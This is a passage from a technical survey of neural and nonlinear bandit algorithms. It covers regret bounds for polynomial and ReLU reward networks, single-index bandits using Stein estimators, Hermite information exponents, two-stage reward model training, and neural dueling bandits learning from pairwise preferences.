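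The expected value of the average is proportional to Ma, because the other terms cancel by symmetry. Multiplying by M scales the component along each vⱼ by λⱼ, so the component along v₁ grows relative to the rest. This component is small at the start, but the noise in the average is spread over all d directions, so it doesn't hide the growth. About d² samples per repetition are enough when λ₁ is well above |λ₂|, and the number of repetitions is logarithmic in d.

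The regret is of order √(κ³d²T), where κ = λ₁/(λ₁ − |λ₂|). With one unit, κ = 1 and this matches the lower bound of d√T. If |λ₂| is within 10% of λ₁, κ is at least 10 and the bound is more than 31 times as large as with one unit. A variant whose bound does not depend on the gap between λ₁ and |λ₂| has regret of order k^(4/3)·(dT)^(2/3) when λ₁ is constant.

Two earlier papers had conjectured that √(d³T) was the best possible rate for closely related problems. θ takes about d bits to describe, and a random action has a squared signal of about 1/d², so a non-adaptive learner needs about d² samples per bit, or d³ in total. An adaptive learner that has decoded j bits can use them to choose better actions, which raises the squared signal to about j/d². The next bit then takes about d²/j samples, and summing over all d bits gives about d²·log d. For d = 100, this is about 46,000 samples, compared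 with a million for the non-adaptive learner.

For p ≥ 3 the averages are biased, but Huang and colleagues prove that the actions still converge to v₁ from a good enough start. They give two regret bounds, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on p:

√(k·dᵖ·T) and k·dᵖ/λ₁ + √(k·d²·T)

The second bound is better for long runs, and its first term is the regret from an initial burn-in phase. In general, no algorithm can improve the first bound's dependence on d. Huang and colleagues show this with a lower bound of order √(dᵖT)/pᵖ, which holds even for a product of p linear functions.

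If the rewards have no noise, the burn-in period disappears, and the vectors vⱼ no longer have to be orthogonal. A polynomial network with k units has about dk unknown weights, and Huang and colleagues prove that 2dk random actions almost surely determine the whole reward function. With 100 inputs, five units and degree p = 4, that is 1,000 actions, while optimistic algorithms can need on the order of dᵖ, or 10⁸ here. The theorem doesn't bound the time needed to solve the resulting polynomial equations. Small errors in the rewards could also change the solution greatly, and Huang and colleagues leave general polynomials with noisy rewards as an open problem.

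### OFU-ReLU: learn which units are active, then use a linear bandit

A ReLU network is linear wherever its units don't switch on or off. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* uses this fact to turn the problem into a linear bandit. The reward is

h(x) = ReLU(θ₁·x) + … + ReLU(θₖ·x)

and the learner can play any x on the unit sphere. The analysis makes four assumptions about the network:

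- Every weight vector θᵢ, which the paper calls a neuron, has length 1.
- Any two neurons are at least a distance α₀ apart, and each is at least α₀ from the negative of the other.
- Every output weight is 1.
- No unit has an offset.

The algorithm, OFU-ReLU, first plays random actions for t₀ rounds and fits a network of the same form by least squares. It then freezes the fitted pattern of active units, treating unit i as active at x when θ̃ᵢ·x ≥ 0, where θ̃ᵢ is the unit's fitted weight vector. If this pattern is right, the reward is linear in dk features, which consist of one copy of x for each unit, set to zero where the unit is inactive. For the remaining rounds, the algorithm runs the linear UCB algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues on these features, avoiding actions close to a fitted boundary, where the pattern may be wrong.

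The fit can identify neurons because the reward bends at each neuron's boundary, and a fitted network can reproduce that bend only with a neuron that has nearly the same boundary. But θᵢ and −θᵢ have the same boundary, so the theorem determines each neuron only up to its sign. Sometimes no amount of data can determine the signs. For example, if three neurons in a plane are 120° apart, they add up to zero, so reversing all three leaves the reward unchanged at every x.

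OFU-ReLU deals with this by adding another dk features, so its linear bandit has 2dk dimensions. One extra copy of x would be enough, giving d(k + 1) dimensions, because reversing a neuron changes its output by a linear function of x.

### How long the random phase has to be

Let ν be the smallest value of |θᵢ·x*| over all units, where x* is the best action. This is the gap between the best action and the nearest boundary. The frozen pattern is correct at x* if every neuron's error, up to sign, is at most ν/2. According to the paper's Theorem 3.2, after n random actions the error is at most a constant times

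k · d^(1/4) · ζ^(1/4), where ζ is of order √(k⁵d/n)

To bring this below ν/2, ζ must be at most of order ν⁴/(k⁴d). Since n is of order k⁵d/ζ², substituting this value gives

t₀ of order k⁵d · k⁸d²/ν⁸ = k¹³d³/ν⁸

The theorem also applies only when ζ is below about 1/(k⁴d³), which by the same calculation requires k¹³d⁷ samples. A third condition requires k¹³d³/α₀⁸, though the paper treats α₀ as a constant. The full regret bound is therefore

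k¹⁴d³·max(1/ν⁸, d⁴) + kd√T

up to constants and logarithms. The second term has the same √T growth as for linear rewards, with no effective dimension.

In the first term, k¹³d⁷ is about 8 × 10¹⁰ for two units in ten dimensions, and the explicit constants in the proof multiply this by about 2 × 10³⁰. The true requirement is probably far smaller. For a single unit the bound is of order d⁷, while Rajaraman and colleagues' general bound gives a burn-in of only about d² for the same reward. In the paper's experiments, OFU-ReLU explored for only 20 of 1,000 rounds and still had lower regret than linear UCB and three versions of NeuralUCB, including one that used the true network architecture.

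### The gap can't be very small

The paper proves that ν is positive but gives no lower bound on it. A short argument shows that ν is at least 1/(2k). Since ReLU(u) is at least u and at least 0, the best reward is at least the length of the sum of any subset of the neurons. Let s be the sum of the neurons active at x*. The best reward is s·x*, which can't exceed the length of s, so it equals that length and x* points along s.

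Removing an active neuron θᵢ from the sum s can't make the sum longer, so θᵢ·s ≥ 1/2. Adding an inactive neuron θᵢ can't make it longer either, so θᵢ·s ≤ −1/2. In both cases |θᵢ·x*| is at least 1/2 divided by the length of s. That length is at most k, so |θᵢ·x*| ≥ 1/(2k).

A learner can therefore run OFU-ReLU with ν set to 1/(2k). The paper instead proposes a second algorithm, OFU-ReLU+, for learners that don't know ν. It works in batches of increasing length and lowers its guess for ν from one batch to the next. When the batch length doubles and the guess shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/32) each time, the paper states a regret of order k¹⁴d⁷ + k¹⁴d³·T^(1/4) + kd√T.

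This expression leaves out the regret from the batches in which the guess is still too high, because that regret doesn't grow with T. The proof bounds it by 2k·(ν₀/ν)³² times the parameter that sets the first batch's length, where ν₀ is the initial guess. If ν₀ = 1 and ν = 1/4, the factor (ν₀/ν)³² is about 2 × 10¹⁹. Starting from the known bound of 1/(2k) avoids this factor.

Both the paper's proof and the argument above need every output weight to be 1. Suppose the reward is ReLU(θ₁·x) − ReLU(θ₂·x), with the two neurons 60° apart. Moving x toward θ₁ raises the reward until the second unit becomes active, then lowers it. The best action therefore lies on the second unit's boundary, where the reward is 0.87, so the gap ν is zero and the random phase would never end. The paper notes that most of its proofs extend to output weights of 1 and −1, but the guarantee of a positive gap doesn't.

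### Why the exponential lower bound still stands

None of these results covers the network that produced the exponential lower bound, a single ReLU unit with an offset of 0.9. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound is exponential for that network. Rescaled so that its peak is 1, the link is f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.9), which is zero for every x up to 0.9. The integral in their bound then divides by zero unless its starting point, √(c·log T/d) for some constant c, is at least 1/2, so T must be at least exp(d/(4c)).

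A nonconstant polynomial reward can't be flat in this way. It takes any given value only on a set of actions with zero volume, so random actions almost always carry some information. But the link xᵖ becomes a narrow peak as p grows, and the burn-in period, which scales as dᵖ, grows exponentially with p. With d = 100 inputs and p = 10, it is about 10²⁰ rounds.

The guarantee for OFU-ReLU assumes that no unit has an offset, which rules out a hidden peak. Adding a constant coordinate to every action does not extend the theorem to units with offsets, even though θ·a − 0.9 is the inner product of (θ, −0.9) and (a, 1). The theorem needs random actions from the whole of the higher-dimensional sphere, and the learner could play only a thin slice of it. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* cites Dong and colleagues as evidence that some restriction on the network is necessary.

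Concave rewards, as in the previous section, can't have hidden peaks either. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (2026) studies the equivalent problem of minimising a convex loss, when the loss depends on one hidden direction. The regret is polynomial even if the loss isn't monotone.

### Deeper networks

The second phase of OFU-ReLU would extend to deeper ReLU networks. When the pattern of active units is fixed, a network with two hidden layers of k units is linear in dk² features, one copy of x for each path through the network. The first phase is harder to extend because the boundaries of second-layer units bend wherever a first-layer unit switches, so the argument that identifies neurons from straight boundaries no longer applies. The paper leaves networks with several layers to future work.

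Recent guarantees for deeper networks rely on other assumptions. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) allows any number of layers L, but its analysis uses the neural tangent kernel and assumes a width of at least order T¹⁶L²⁷. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most practical deep reinforcement learning systems violate the conditions for this kind of analysis. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves error and regret bounds for deep ReLU reward models without the tangent kernel. It makes assumptions about the dataset's structure instead, so it doesn't address how a learner should explore to collect one.

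## Learning a hidden direction when the shape of the reward is unknown

The learners in the previous section knew the form of the reward and only had to find its weights. In a single-index bandit, the mean reward is f(θ·x), and the learner knows neither the direction θ nor the link function f. This is the simplest model of feature learning, because the reward depends on a single feature, θ·x. Once the learner has found that feature, it only has to learn a function of one number.

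The neural tangent kernel can't exploit the fact that the reward depends on a single direction θ, because its features are fixed before training. All spherical harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, whatever θ is. In 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million harmonics of degree 4, and a kernel learner needs roughly that many samples to fit a reward of degree 4, even if it depends only on θ. A network whose weights turn towards θ during training can need far fewer.

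### Finding the direction without the link

Suppose all contexts come independently from one distribution with density p. The score of this density is S(x) = −∇log p(x), which is simply x for a standard normal distribution. If the learner picks actions at random and multiplies each reward r by the score of its context, the average is

E[r·S(X)] = −∫ f(θ·x)·∇p(x) dx = ∫ p(x)·∇f(θ·x) dx = μ·θ, where μ = E[f′(θ·X)]

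The first step holds because the noise averages to zero, and the second is integration by parts. So the average of reward times context points along θ whatever f is, and the average slope μ sets its length. For example, if f(u) = u³, θ has length 1 and the contexts are standard normal, then μ is 3 and the average is 3θ. This average is called the Stein estimator, after the identity used to derive it.

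Kang, Liu and colleagues brought this estimator to bandits with an unknown link in *Single Index Bandits* (2025). They cap each coordinate of r·S(x) so that a few extreme values can't dominate the average. After n random actions, the error is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate for linear regression. The estimate is a single average, so computing it requires no optimisation.

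### Increasing links and general links

If f is increasing, the learner doesn't need to learn f, because the best action is the one with the largest θ·x. Kang and colleagues' algorithm for this case, ESTOR, works in epochs that double in length. It takes random actions in the first epoch, and in each later epoch it takes the action with the largest θ̂·x, where θ̂ is estimated from the previous epoch's data. It needs no deliberate exploration after the first epoch, because each round has K new random contexts.

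Greedy choice does change the distribution of the contexts the learner plays, so the score of p no longer gives the right answer. But the learner can calculate the new distribution. A context x is chosen only if the other K − 1 have smaller projections, so the density of the chosen context is

K · p(x) · F(θ̂·x)^(K−1)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of θ̂·X. Using the score of this density, Kang and colleagues prove regret of order d·K^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithms. For normal contexts the factor K^(3/2) improves to √(log K).

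If f can go up and down, the learner has to estimate it as well as θ. A second algorithm, GSTOR, uses one batch of random actions to estimate θ and another of equal size to estimate f by local averaging along θ̂. It then acts greedily. Its regret is of order d^(3/8)·T^(3/4) when contexts are normally distributed. The theorem requires T to be at least of order d^7.5, which is about 30 million rounds in ten dimensions.

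In Kang and colleagues' simulations with four increasing links and 10,000 rounds, ESTOR did about as well as the best algorithms given the correct link. Those algorithms did much worse when given the wrong one.

### The best rate for general links

Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits*, improved T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) and proved that no algorithm can do better in general. They assume that f is bounded and has a bounded slope. Their algorithm, ZoomSIB-UCB, has two phases:

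1. For about d²·T^(2/3) rounds, the learner plays random actions. It then computes the Stein estimate and fixes it for good.
2. The learner divides the range of θ̂·x into about T^(1/3) bins of width T^(−1/3) and treats each bin as one action in an ordinary bandit problem. In each round it looks at which bins contain a context on offer, and picks the one with the highest average reward plus a UCB bonus.

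The first phase is just long enough for the error in θ̂ to move a context's projection by at most half a bin. In the second phase, treating all contexts in a bin as equal adds regret of at most a constant times T^(−1/3) per round, or T^(2/3) in total. Learning the values of N bins adds regret of about √(NT), which is also T^(2/3). Narrower bins would reduce the first source of regret and increase the second.

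The total regret is of order d²·T^(2/3), up to logarithms. This bound is below T only if T exceeds d⁶, and below the GSTOR bound only if T exceeds d^19.5. For d = 10, these thresholds are a million rounds and about 3 × 10¹⁹ rounds. The dependence on d is probably loose, since ZoomSIB-UCB had lower regret than GSTOR in simulations with d = 10 and T = 40,000. Even without logarithms, the prescribed first phase would have lasted about 117,000 rounds, longer than the whole simulation, so Dey and colleagues ended it once the estimate of θ had stabilized. With a quadratic link, that took only 1.8% of the rounds.

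The lower bound comes from hiding a small bump in an otherwise flat reward. The problem has one dimension, and the learner can be assumed to know θ. The interval from 0 to 1 is divided into N = T^(1/3) pieces, each with a bump of height 1/(2N) that points up or down. Each round offers so many contexts that the learner can almost always choose any piece. Telling whether one bump points up takes about N² plays in that piece, so checking all the pieces takes about N³ = T plays. If only one bump points up, the learner therefore spends much of the run in other pieces and loses about T^(−1/3) per round. A gentle ramp between −1 and 0 keeps the average slope positive, so the Stein estimator would still work, and the T^(2/3) rate comes entirely from learning the link.

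### What the Stein estimator takes for granted

These results require contexts to be drawn independently from a distribution whose density the learner knows. Dey and colleagues suggest estimating the density from logged data, which is hard when contexts have many dimensions.

They also need the average slope μ not to be zero or close to it. If f(u) = u² and the contexts are symmetric around zero, positive and negative slopes cancel and the Stein estimate is pure noise. Dey and colleagues leave open whether another technique can remove this condition.

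When the number of actions is fixed, the T^(2/3) rate can be achieved without these assumptions. A grid that approximates every direction and every link of bounded slope to within T^(−1/3) has a size whose logarithm is of order T^(1/3) + d·log T. By the argument given earlier for SquareCB, running Vovk's forecaster on this grid gives regret of order √K·(T^(2/3) + √(dT)), up to logarithms, for any sequence of bounded contexts. As before, the forecaster takes far too much computation to run, whereas the Stein estimator's assumptions make the computation easy.

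### Using ranks when the density is unknown

*Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (Ma and Cai, 2025) avoids the density by assuming monotonicity. It studies a fixed set of actions, each with its own direction and link, and one context per round. For each action, the learner uses pairs of past observations to pick the direction v for which the higher reward most often goes with the larger v·x. This works if a larger θ·x makes an observation more likely to have the higher reward of a pair. The conditions this needs, unlike normality, can still hold when the learner selects its own data. However, the number of correctly ordered pairs is a step function of v, so gradient descent can't maximise it directly.

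Their regret rate depends on the smoothness s of the links, roughly the number of derivatives they have, and on a margin parameter α. The chance that the best action beats the next best by less than δ must be at most of order δ^α. Up to logarithms, the regret is

T^(1 − s(1+α)/(2s+1)) + T·(d/T)^((1+α)/2)

with a matching lower bound for a range of s and α. When s = 1 and α = 0 this is T^(2/3) + √(dT), and when s = α = 1 it is T^(1/3) + d. The dimension appears only in the second term, which is the cost of finding the directions.

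Monotonicity gave √T regret for ESTOR but doesn't here, because the actions have different link functions. To choose between two actions, the learner has to compare f₁(θ₁·x) with f₂(θ₂·x), so it needs the values of both functions.

The learner also needs to know s. Ma and Cai prove that any algorithm with the optimal rate for s = 2 and α = 1 must have regret above the optimum by a factor of order T^(4/15) on some problems with s = 1. This factor is about 40 for a million rounds. The learner can avoid this increase if the links satisfy an extra condition that makes their smoothness detectable from the data.

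*Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (Arya, Bhattacharjee and Sriperumbudur, 2026) also gives each action its own direction and link, but again uses the Stein estimator and assumes a known density. Its ε-greedy algorithm gives confidence intervals for both θ and f that become accurate as the data grow.

### Hermite polynomials and the two exponents

None of these algorithms trains a network. To analyse one that does, theorists expand the link in Hermite polynomials, which begin

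He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = u² − 1, He₃(u) = u³ − 3u, He₄(u) = u⁴ − 6u² + 3

Any two different Hermite polynomials Heₖ are uncorrelated when evaluated at a standard normal variable G. The information exponent of f is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E[f(G)·Heₖ(G)] is not zero. For k = 1 this expectation equals the average slope μ, so with standard normal contexts the Stein estimator works exactly when the information exponent is 1.

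The exponent matters because a neuron with random weights w has an inner product of only about 1/√d with θ. The degree-k part of the link pulls w towards θ in the average gradient with a strength proportional to (w·θ)^(k−1), or about d^(−(k−1)/2), so the lowest degree present dominates. If that degree is k, overcoming the noise takes about d^(k−1) samples for k ≥ 2, and about d for k = 1.

A learner can sometimes lower the exponent by transforming the rewards before training. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of f can achieve. Take f = −He₄, which has a maximum of 6 at u = ±√3. Its information exponent is 4. Squaring the reward gives

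E[f(G)²·He₂(G)] = E[G⁸ − 12G⁶ + 42G⁴ − 36G² + 9 times (G² − 1)] = 216 − 24 = 192

which isn't zero, so f² has a component of degree 2. No transformation can produce one of degree 1, because f is symmetric. The generative exponent is therefore 2. In 100 dimensions, this reduces the number of samples from about a million to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Link f(u) | Information exponent | Generative exponent |
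|---|---|---|
| u or ReLU(u) | 1 | 1 |
| u² | 2 | 2 |
| −He₄(u) | 4 | 2 |
| u²·exp(−u²) | 4 | 4 |

*Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives the information exponents in the first, second and last rows. Every nonconstant polynomial has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, because the learner can replace the reward with a label that records whether its absolute value exceeds some large threshold. This happens only when |u| is large, so the label has a component of degree 2.

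### A reward model trained in two stages

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer reward model whose first layer has to find θ. The contexts are standard normal samples from the reference policy, and the link is a polynomial that is bounded above. The learner trains the first layer, freezes it, then fits the output weights. The resulting reward model defines a tilted policy.

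In the first stage, each example with observed reward y gets the weight exp(y/τ₁), so high rewards count more. The temperature τ₁ is separate from the one the final policy uses. Near the start of training, the reward enters the gradient mainly through

y·exp(y/τ₁) = y + y²/τ₁ + y³/(2τ₁²) + …

The weighting supplies the powers of y that lower the exponent, without a separate transformation step. For f = −He₄, the first term has no component of degree 2, but the second contributes 192/τ₁. As τ₁ grows, the weights become nearly equal and this signal fades. If τ₁ is too low, a few misleading high-reward examples can dominate. Higuchi and colleagues prove that any fixed τ₁ works if it is above a certain constant that doesn't depend on d. An earlier analysis needed a temperature that grew with log d, which weakened the signal.

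Let p be the generative exponent and I the smallest power of f that achieves it. Up to logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

- **To reach a clear correlation with θ:** τ₁^(2(I−1)) · d^max(p−1, 1)
- **To then reach an inner product of 1 − ε:** τ₁^(2(I−1)) · d/ε²

For −He₄, with p = I = 2, these are τ₁²·d and τ₁²·d/ε². The guarantee covers a constant fraction of the neurons and requires an activation function with a suitable Hermite component. The analysis follows only the leading part of the gradient, which ignores the network's own output. This approximation is reasonable while the output weights are small.

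### The value of the tilted policy

In the second stage, the learner fits the output weights by regularised least squares on n new samples. It weights each example by exp(y/τ₂), where y is the observed reward and τ₂ is the temperature of the tilted policy it will deploy. This gives more weight to examples whose noise raised the observed reward, so the model overestimates rewards by the same amount for every context. This constant error does not change the tilted policy.

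Higuchi and colleagues compare the true mean reward of this policy with that of a target, the policy tilted by the true reward at temperature τ*. If the link has ordinary quadratic peaks and the temperatures are low, the gap is at most of order

½·|τ* − τ₂| + C·τ₂ + M·D·[τ₂^(−7/4)·(1/N + ε) + τ₂^(−11/8)·(n·δ)^(−1/4)]

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The first term is the cost of deploying at the wrong temperature. For −He₄, for instance, the ideal tilted policy earns about 6 − τ₂/2 on average. The second term arises because the analysis confines the policy to contexts whose projections onto the relevant directions have length at most R. In the last term, N is the number of neurons, M is the largest absolute reward within that region, and D measures how poorly the weighted training data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one.

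Lowering τ₂ brings the policy closer to a low-temperature target but amplifies the model's errors. Halving τ₂ while keeping the sampling error in the bound constant requires about 45 times as many samples, even if D stays the same. Higuchi and colleagues therefore fix a tolerance for the learning error and call a temperature admissible if the bound stays within that tolerance. The learner should use τ* if it is admissible, and otherwise the admissible temperature with the smallest sum of the first two terms.

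The restriction is much tighter in the more realistic case where the weights come from an earlier reward model instead of the observed rewards. If that model is wrong about where rewards are high, the fit concentrates on the wrong contexts. Let q be the number of dimensions spanned by θ and the neurons' weight vectors. In the worst case, halving τ₂ now multiplies the samples needed by 2^(4+q), which is about 16,000 for q = 10. Because some neurons may never align with θ, q can be as large as d. More detailed knowledge of the earlier model's peaks can reduce this exponent.

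The second stage has no explicit guarantee in terms of d. Its constants depend on the frozen neurons and on R, which must be at least of order √q. With R = 10, M is already about 9,400 for −He₄, although the best reward is 6. The theory therefore explains how the first layer can find θ quickly, but gives only a rough idea of how many samples a good policy needs.

### Networks that choose their own data

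Higuchi and colleagues' learner never chooses what to sample. The closest result for a network that does is by Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They train a single unit f(w·a) on actions that the unit itself suggests, when the link f is known. In each round, the learner plays

a = √(1 − σ²)·w + σ·z

where z is a random unit vector at right angles to the current weights w. It then takes one gradient step on the squared prediction error and rescales w to length 1. If z happens to lean towards θ, the reward tends to be higher, so on average the step turns w towards θ. The weights move from almost no correlation with θ to nearly perfect alignment, far outside the tangent-kernel regime.

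Up to logarithmic factors, the regret for the cubic link matches that of the best algorithm in the previous section, which ran a series of separate tests. The information exponent doesn't predict the length of the burn-in, because it is 1 for every increasing link, while the burn-in is of order d³ for u³ and d⁵ for u⁵.

The proof requires the link to be increasing and either convex or with a slope bounded away from zero for positive inputs. The learner must start with an inner product of at least 1/√d, which it can check with a preliminary test. Monotonicity is hard to avoid. Rajaraman and Han give an example in which the link falls until the inner product reaches 1/3 and then rises to its maximum at 1. If the inner product starts at 0.1 or less, σ is at most 0.1 and the steps are small, the inner product almost certainly never exceeds 0.2, because the gradient pushes w away from θ.

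Other recent guarantees for networks separate feature learning from adaptive choice, or leave it out:

- *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a pre-trained network, explores for two fixed phases and then commits. Its regret is of order (KT)^(4/5) under conditions on K and the width of the last layer. An error in the model adds a term that grows linearly with T.
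- *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* learns features from a separate offline dataset and freezes them before the first round. Its regret theorem takes the quality of those features as given.
- Sun and colleagues' ensemble bound and the analysis in *Neural Logistic Bandits* keep the weights close to their initial values, so the features hardly change.

No regret bound seems to exist yet for a trained network that learns both its features and an unknown link from actions it chose itself. The Hermite analysis relies on normally distributed contexts, and a learner that favours high predicted rewards doesn't produce normally distributed data. ESTOR can correct for its own choices because the original density is known and it selects actions by a single projection. A network's predictions depend on all its neurons, which makes the same correction much harder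 to calculate.

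## Comparisons in place of scores

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a score. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two actions in each round and sees only which one is preferred. It can learn a reward model from these comparisons, and the known guarantees closely resemble those for NeuralUCB. However, the bounds get worse, often exponentially, as the range of rewards grows, and they require all the preferences to come from a single reward function.

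### The protocol and the logistic model

In each round the learner sees K contexts, picks two of them, x and x′, and observes a winner. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that x wins with probability

μ(h(x) − h(x′)), where μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

An action whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The regret in a round is usually the best action's reward minus the average reward of the two chosen actions. The learner therefore has to pick the best action twice to have no regret, even though comparing an action with itself reveals nothing. Weak regret, a more lenient version, counts only the better of the two chosen actions.

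Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. If the learner only compares answers to the same question, adding a different constant for each question doesn't change them either. The learner therefore can't tell whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another. This doesn't matter for choosing the best answer to each question.

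The scale of the differences is identified only because the model fixes the shape of μ. If a tenth of the raters' answers are random clicks, an action that everyone prefers wins 95% of the time. Fitting the logistic model to that rate gives a reward difference of about 2.9, however large the true difference is.

### The smallest slope, κ

When one action nearly always wins, a comparison says little about how much better it is. Raising the reward difference from 0 to 1 increases the win rate by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the win rate by only 1.1 points. The constant κ is the smallest slope of μ over all the reward differences that can occur. The slope at z is μ(z)(1 − μ(z)), so κ depends on the largest difference:

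| Largest reward difference | Win rate of the better action | κ | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

For rewards between 0 and 5, 1/κ is therefore about 150. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives the last figure, for rewards between −5 and 5. That paper and some others write κ for the inverse slope, so κ in their bounds corresponds to 1/κ here.

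### Neural dueling bandits

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, adapted NeuralUCB to comparisons. Their learner trains the network f by minimising

−Σ log μ(f(winner) − f(loser)) + ½mλ‖θ − θ₀‖²

summed over past comparisons. This is the negative log-likelihood of the observed winners plus NeuralUCB's penalty on moving away from the initial weights.

The learner's first action, x₁, is the one with the highest predicted reward. Its second action, x₂, maximises f(x) + w(x, x₁), where f(x) is the predicted reward and w(x, x₁) bounds the error in the predicted reward difference between x and x₁. The value of w(x, x₁) is zero for x₁ and large for actions that past comparisons have not related to x₁. A Thompson sampling version instead draws the second action's advantage over x₁ at random.

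To define w, let z = (g(x; θ₀) − g(x′; θ₀))/√m be the difference between the two actions' gradient features, and let V = (λ/κ)I + Σ zzᵀ, summed over past comparisons. With high probability, the error in the predicted difference is at most

w(x, x′) = (√(d̃ + 2·log(1/δ))/κ + S√(λ/κ) + 1) · √(zᵀV⁻¹z)

plus a linearisation error that vanishes in a very wide network. S is the same norm parameter as in NeuralUCB. The factor 1/κ appears because training matches predicted win probabilities to observed wins, and an error of e in a probability can correspond to an error of e/κ in a reward difference.

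The regret in a round is at most 1.5·w(x₁, x₂). Since x₂ maximises f + w, the best action's true advantage over x₁ is at most f(x₂) − f(x₁) + w(x₁, x₂). The true advantage of x₁ over x₂ is at most f(x₁) − f(x₂) + w(x₁, x₂). Twice the regret equals twice the best action's advantage over x₁ plus the advantage of x₁ over x₂, so it is at most f(x₂) − f(x₁) + 3w(x₁, x₂). This is at most 3w(x₁, x₂), because x₁ has the highest prediction.

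Adding up the bonuses as for NeuralUCB gives regret of order

(√d̃/κ + S/√κ) · √(d̃T)

or d̃√T/κ when S is moderate. With a reward range of 5, the factor 1/κ multiplies the bound by 150, and the number of rounds needed for a given average regret by about 22,500.

Here d̃ is a log-determinant computed from all pairs of actions, weighted by κ. If each pair counts once, it is at most κK times the log-determinant for single actions. Verma and colleagues expect d̃ to be larger than NeuralUCB's because there are more pairs than actions, but under this count it can be larger only when κK is above 1. Since κ is at most 1/4, that requires more than four actions. The more serious problem, which NeuralUCB shares, is that d̃ can grow almost as fast as T for ReLU networks.

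The theorem also requires an invertible kernel matrix and a network width of order T¹⁴/κ³. With a reward range of 5, the factor 1/κ³ alone is about 3.4 million. The proof has a small gap because it defines κ from the true reward differences but also uses it to bound slopes at the network's predicted differences, which can be larger than the true ones. *Neural Logistic Bandits* avoids most of this problem by defining κ over a ball of possible weights.

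The experiments used five actions, five features and networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. On the rewards 10(x·a)² and cos(3x·a), both neural versions had lower regret than linear dueling algorithms, whose regret grew linearly. With the first reward, two actions can differ in reward by about 60 for a typical a, which makes κ about 10⁻²⁶ and the theorem's bound too large to be useful. The learner still did well with a fixed bonus multiplier of 1, so the 1/κ in the bound predicts its behaviour poorly.

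### Does the regret have to grow with 1/κ?

A good learner soon compares mostly good actions with each other. These have similar rewards, so the slope of the logistic function is close to its maximum of 1/4. An analysis that uses the smallest slope in every round doesn't account for this.

*Neural Logistic Bandits* accounts for the variance of each observation. According to a remark in the paper, its analysis extends to pairwise comparisons, where it would reduce the regret from d̃√T/κ to d̃√(T/κ). For a reward range of 5, the factor multiplying d̃√T would fall from 150 (1/κ) to about 12 (1/√κ).

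Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove κ from the leading term altogether. Their algorithm, GINOP, chooses both actions at once, maximising the sum of the two predicted rewards plus the largest disagreement about their difference among all reward functions that fit the data well. Its regret is of order

√(T·D·log N) + D²·log N/κ

where N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class and D is a version of the eluder dimension adapted to logistic feedback. For linear rewards this becomes d√T + d³/κ, and the first term matches a known lower bound. They conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards.

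That conclusion holds only for long runs. With ten features and a reward range of 5, the second term is about 150,000, and the first doesn't reach that size until about 225 million rounds, ignoring constants. The result also doesn't give an efficient method for networks in general. D can be exponential in the dimension for a single ReLU unit with an offset, by the same separate-caps argument as for the ordinary eluder dimension. Nobody has an efficient way to run GINOP for general classes either. In an experiment with a cosine reward, 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, a neural version still had lower regret than both of Verma and colleagues' algorithms.

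Large reward ranges are common in language-model applications, where one response is often clearly better than another. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that bounds exponential in the reward range quickly become vacuous in such applications. The paper gives an algorithm, SE-POPO, that avoids this exponential dependence, which earlier researchers had conjectured might be unavoidable.

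A related exponential factor appears when the learner is also penalized, with weight τ, for moving away from a reference policy. Earlier bounds of order √T then include a factor exponential in the reward range divided by τ, which could be as large as e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, for a range of 5 and τ = 0.1. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) replaces this with a polynomial factor, but its regret bound grows faster than √T, as T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)), which is T^(2/3) for τ = 1. The paper conjectures that some faster growth of this kind is inevitable.

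### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A company that pays people to compare answers cares more about the final model than the answers shown along the way, and it can also choose the questions. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, designed Neural-ADB for this case. In each round, it picks the question with the most uncertain pair of answers. It then picks two answers to that question as in neural dueling bandits, one with the highest predicted reward and a different one with the highest prediction plus bonus. The aim is to minimise the final policy's shortfall on its worst question.

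The paper states that this shortfall falls as √(d̃/T), which improves on earlier methods by a factor of √(d̃·log T). This rate relies on a theorem that is false as stated. According to the theorem, if the covariance of the feature differences that the learner compares has an upper bound, the learner's uncertainty shrinks in every direction. But a learner that always compares along the same direction satisfies any such bound and learns nothing about the other directions.

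A lower bound on the covariance would fix the theorem, but not for wide networks. With p weights, the condition would then require more than 8p²·log(p/δ) comparisons, or about 700 million for a small network with 2,800 weights and δ = 0.05. The condition cannot be met if the network must also be wider than T¹⁴.

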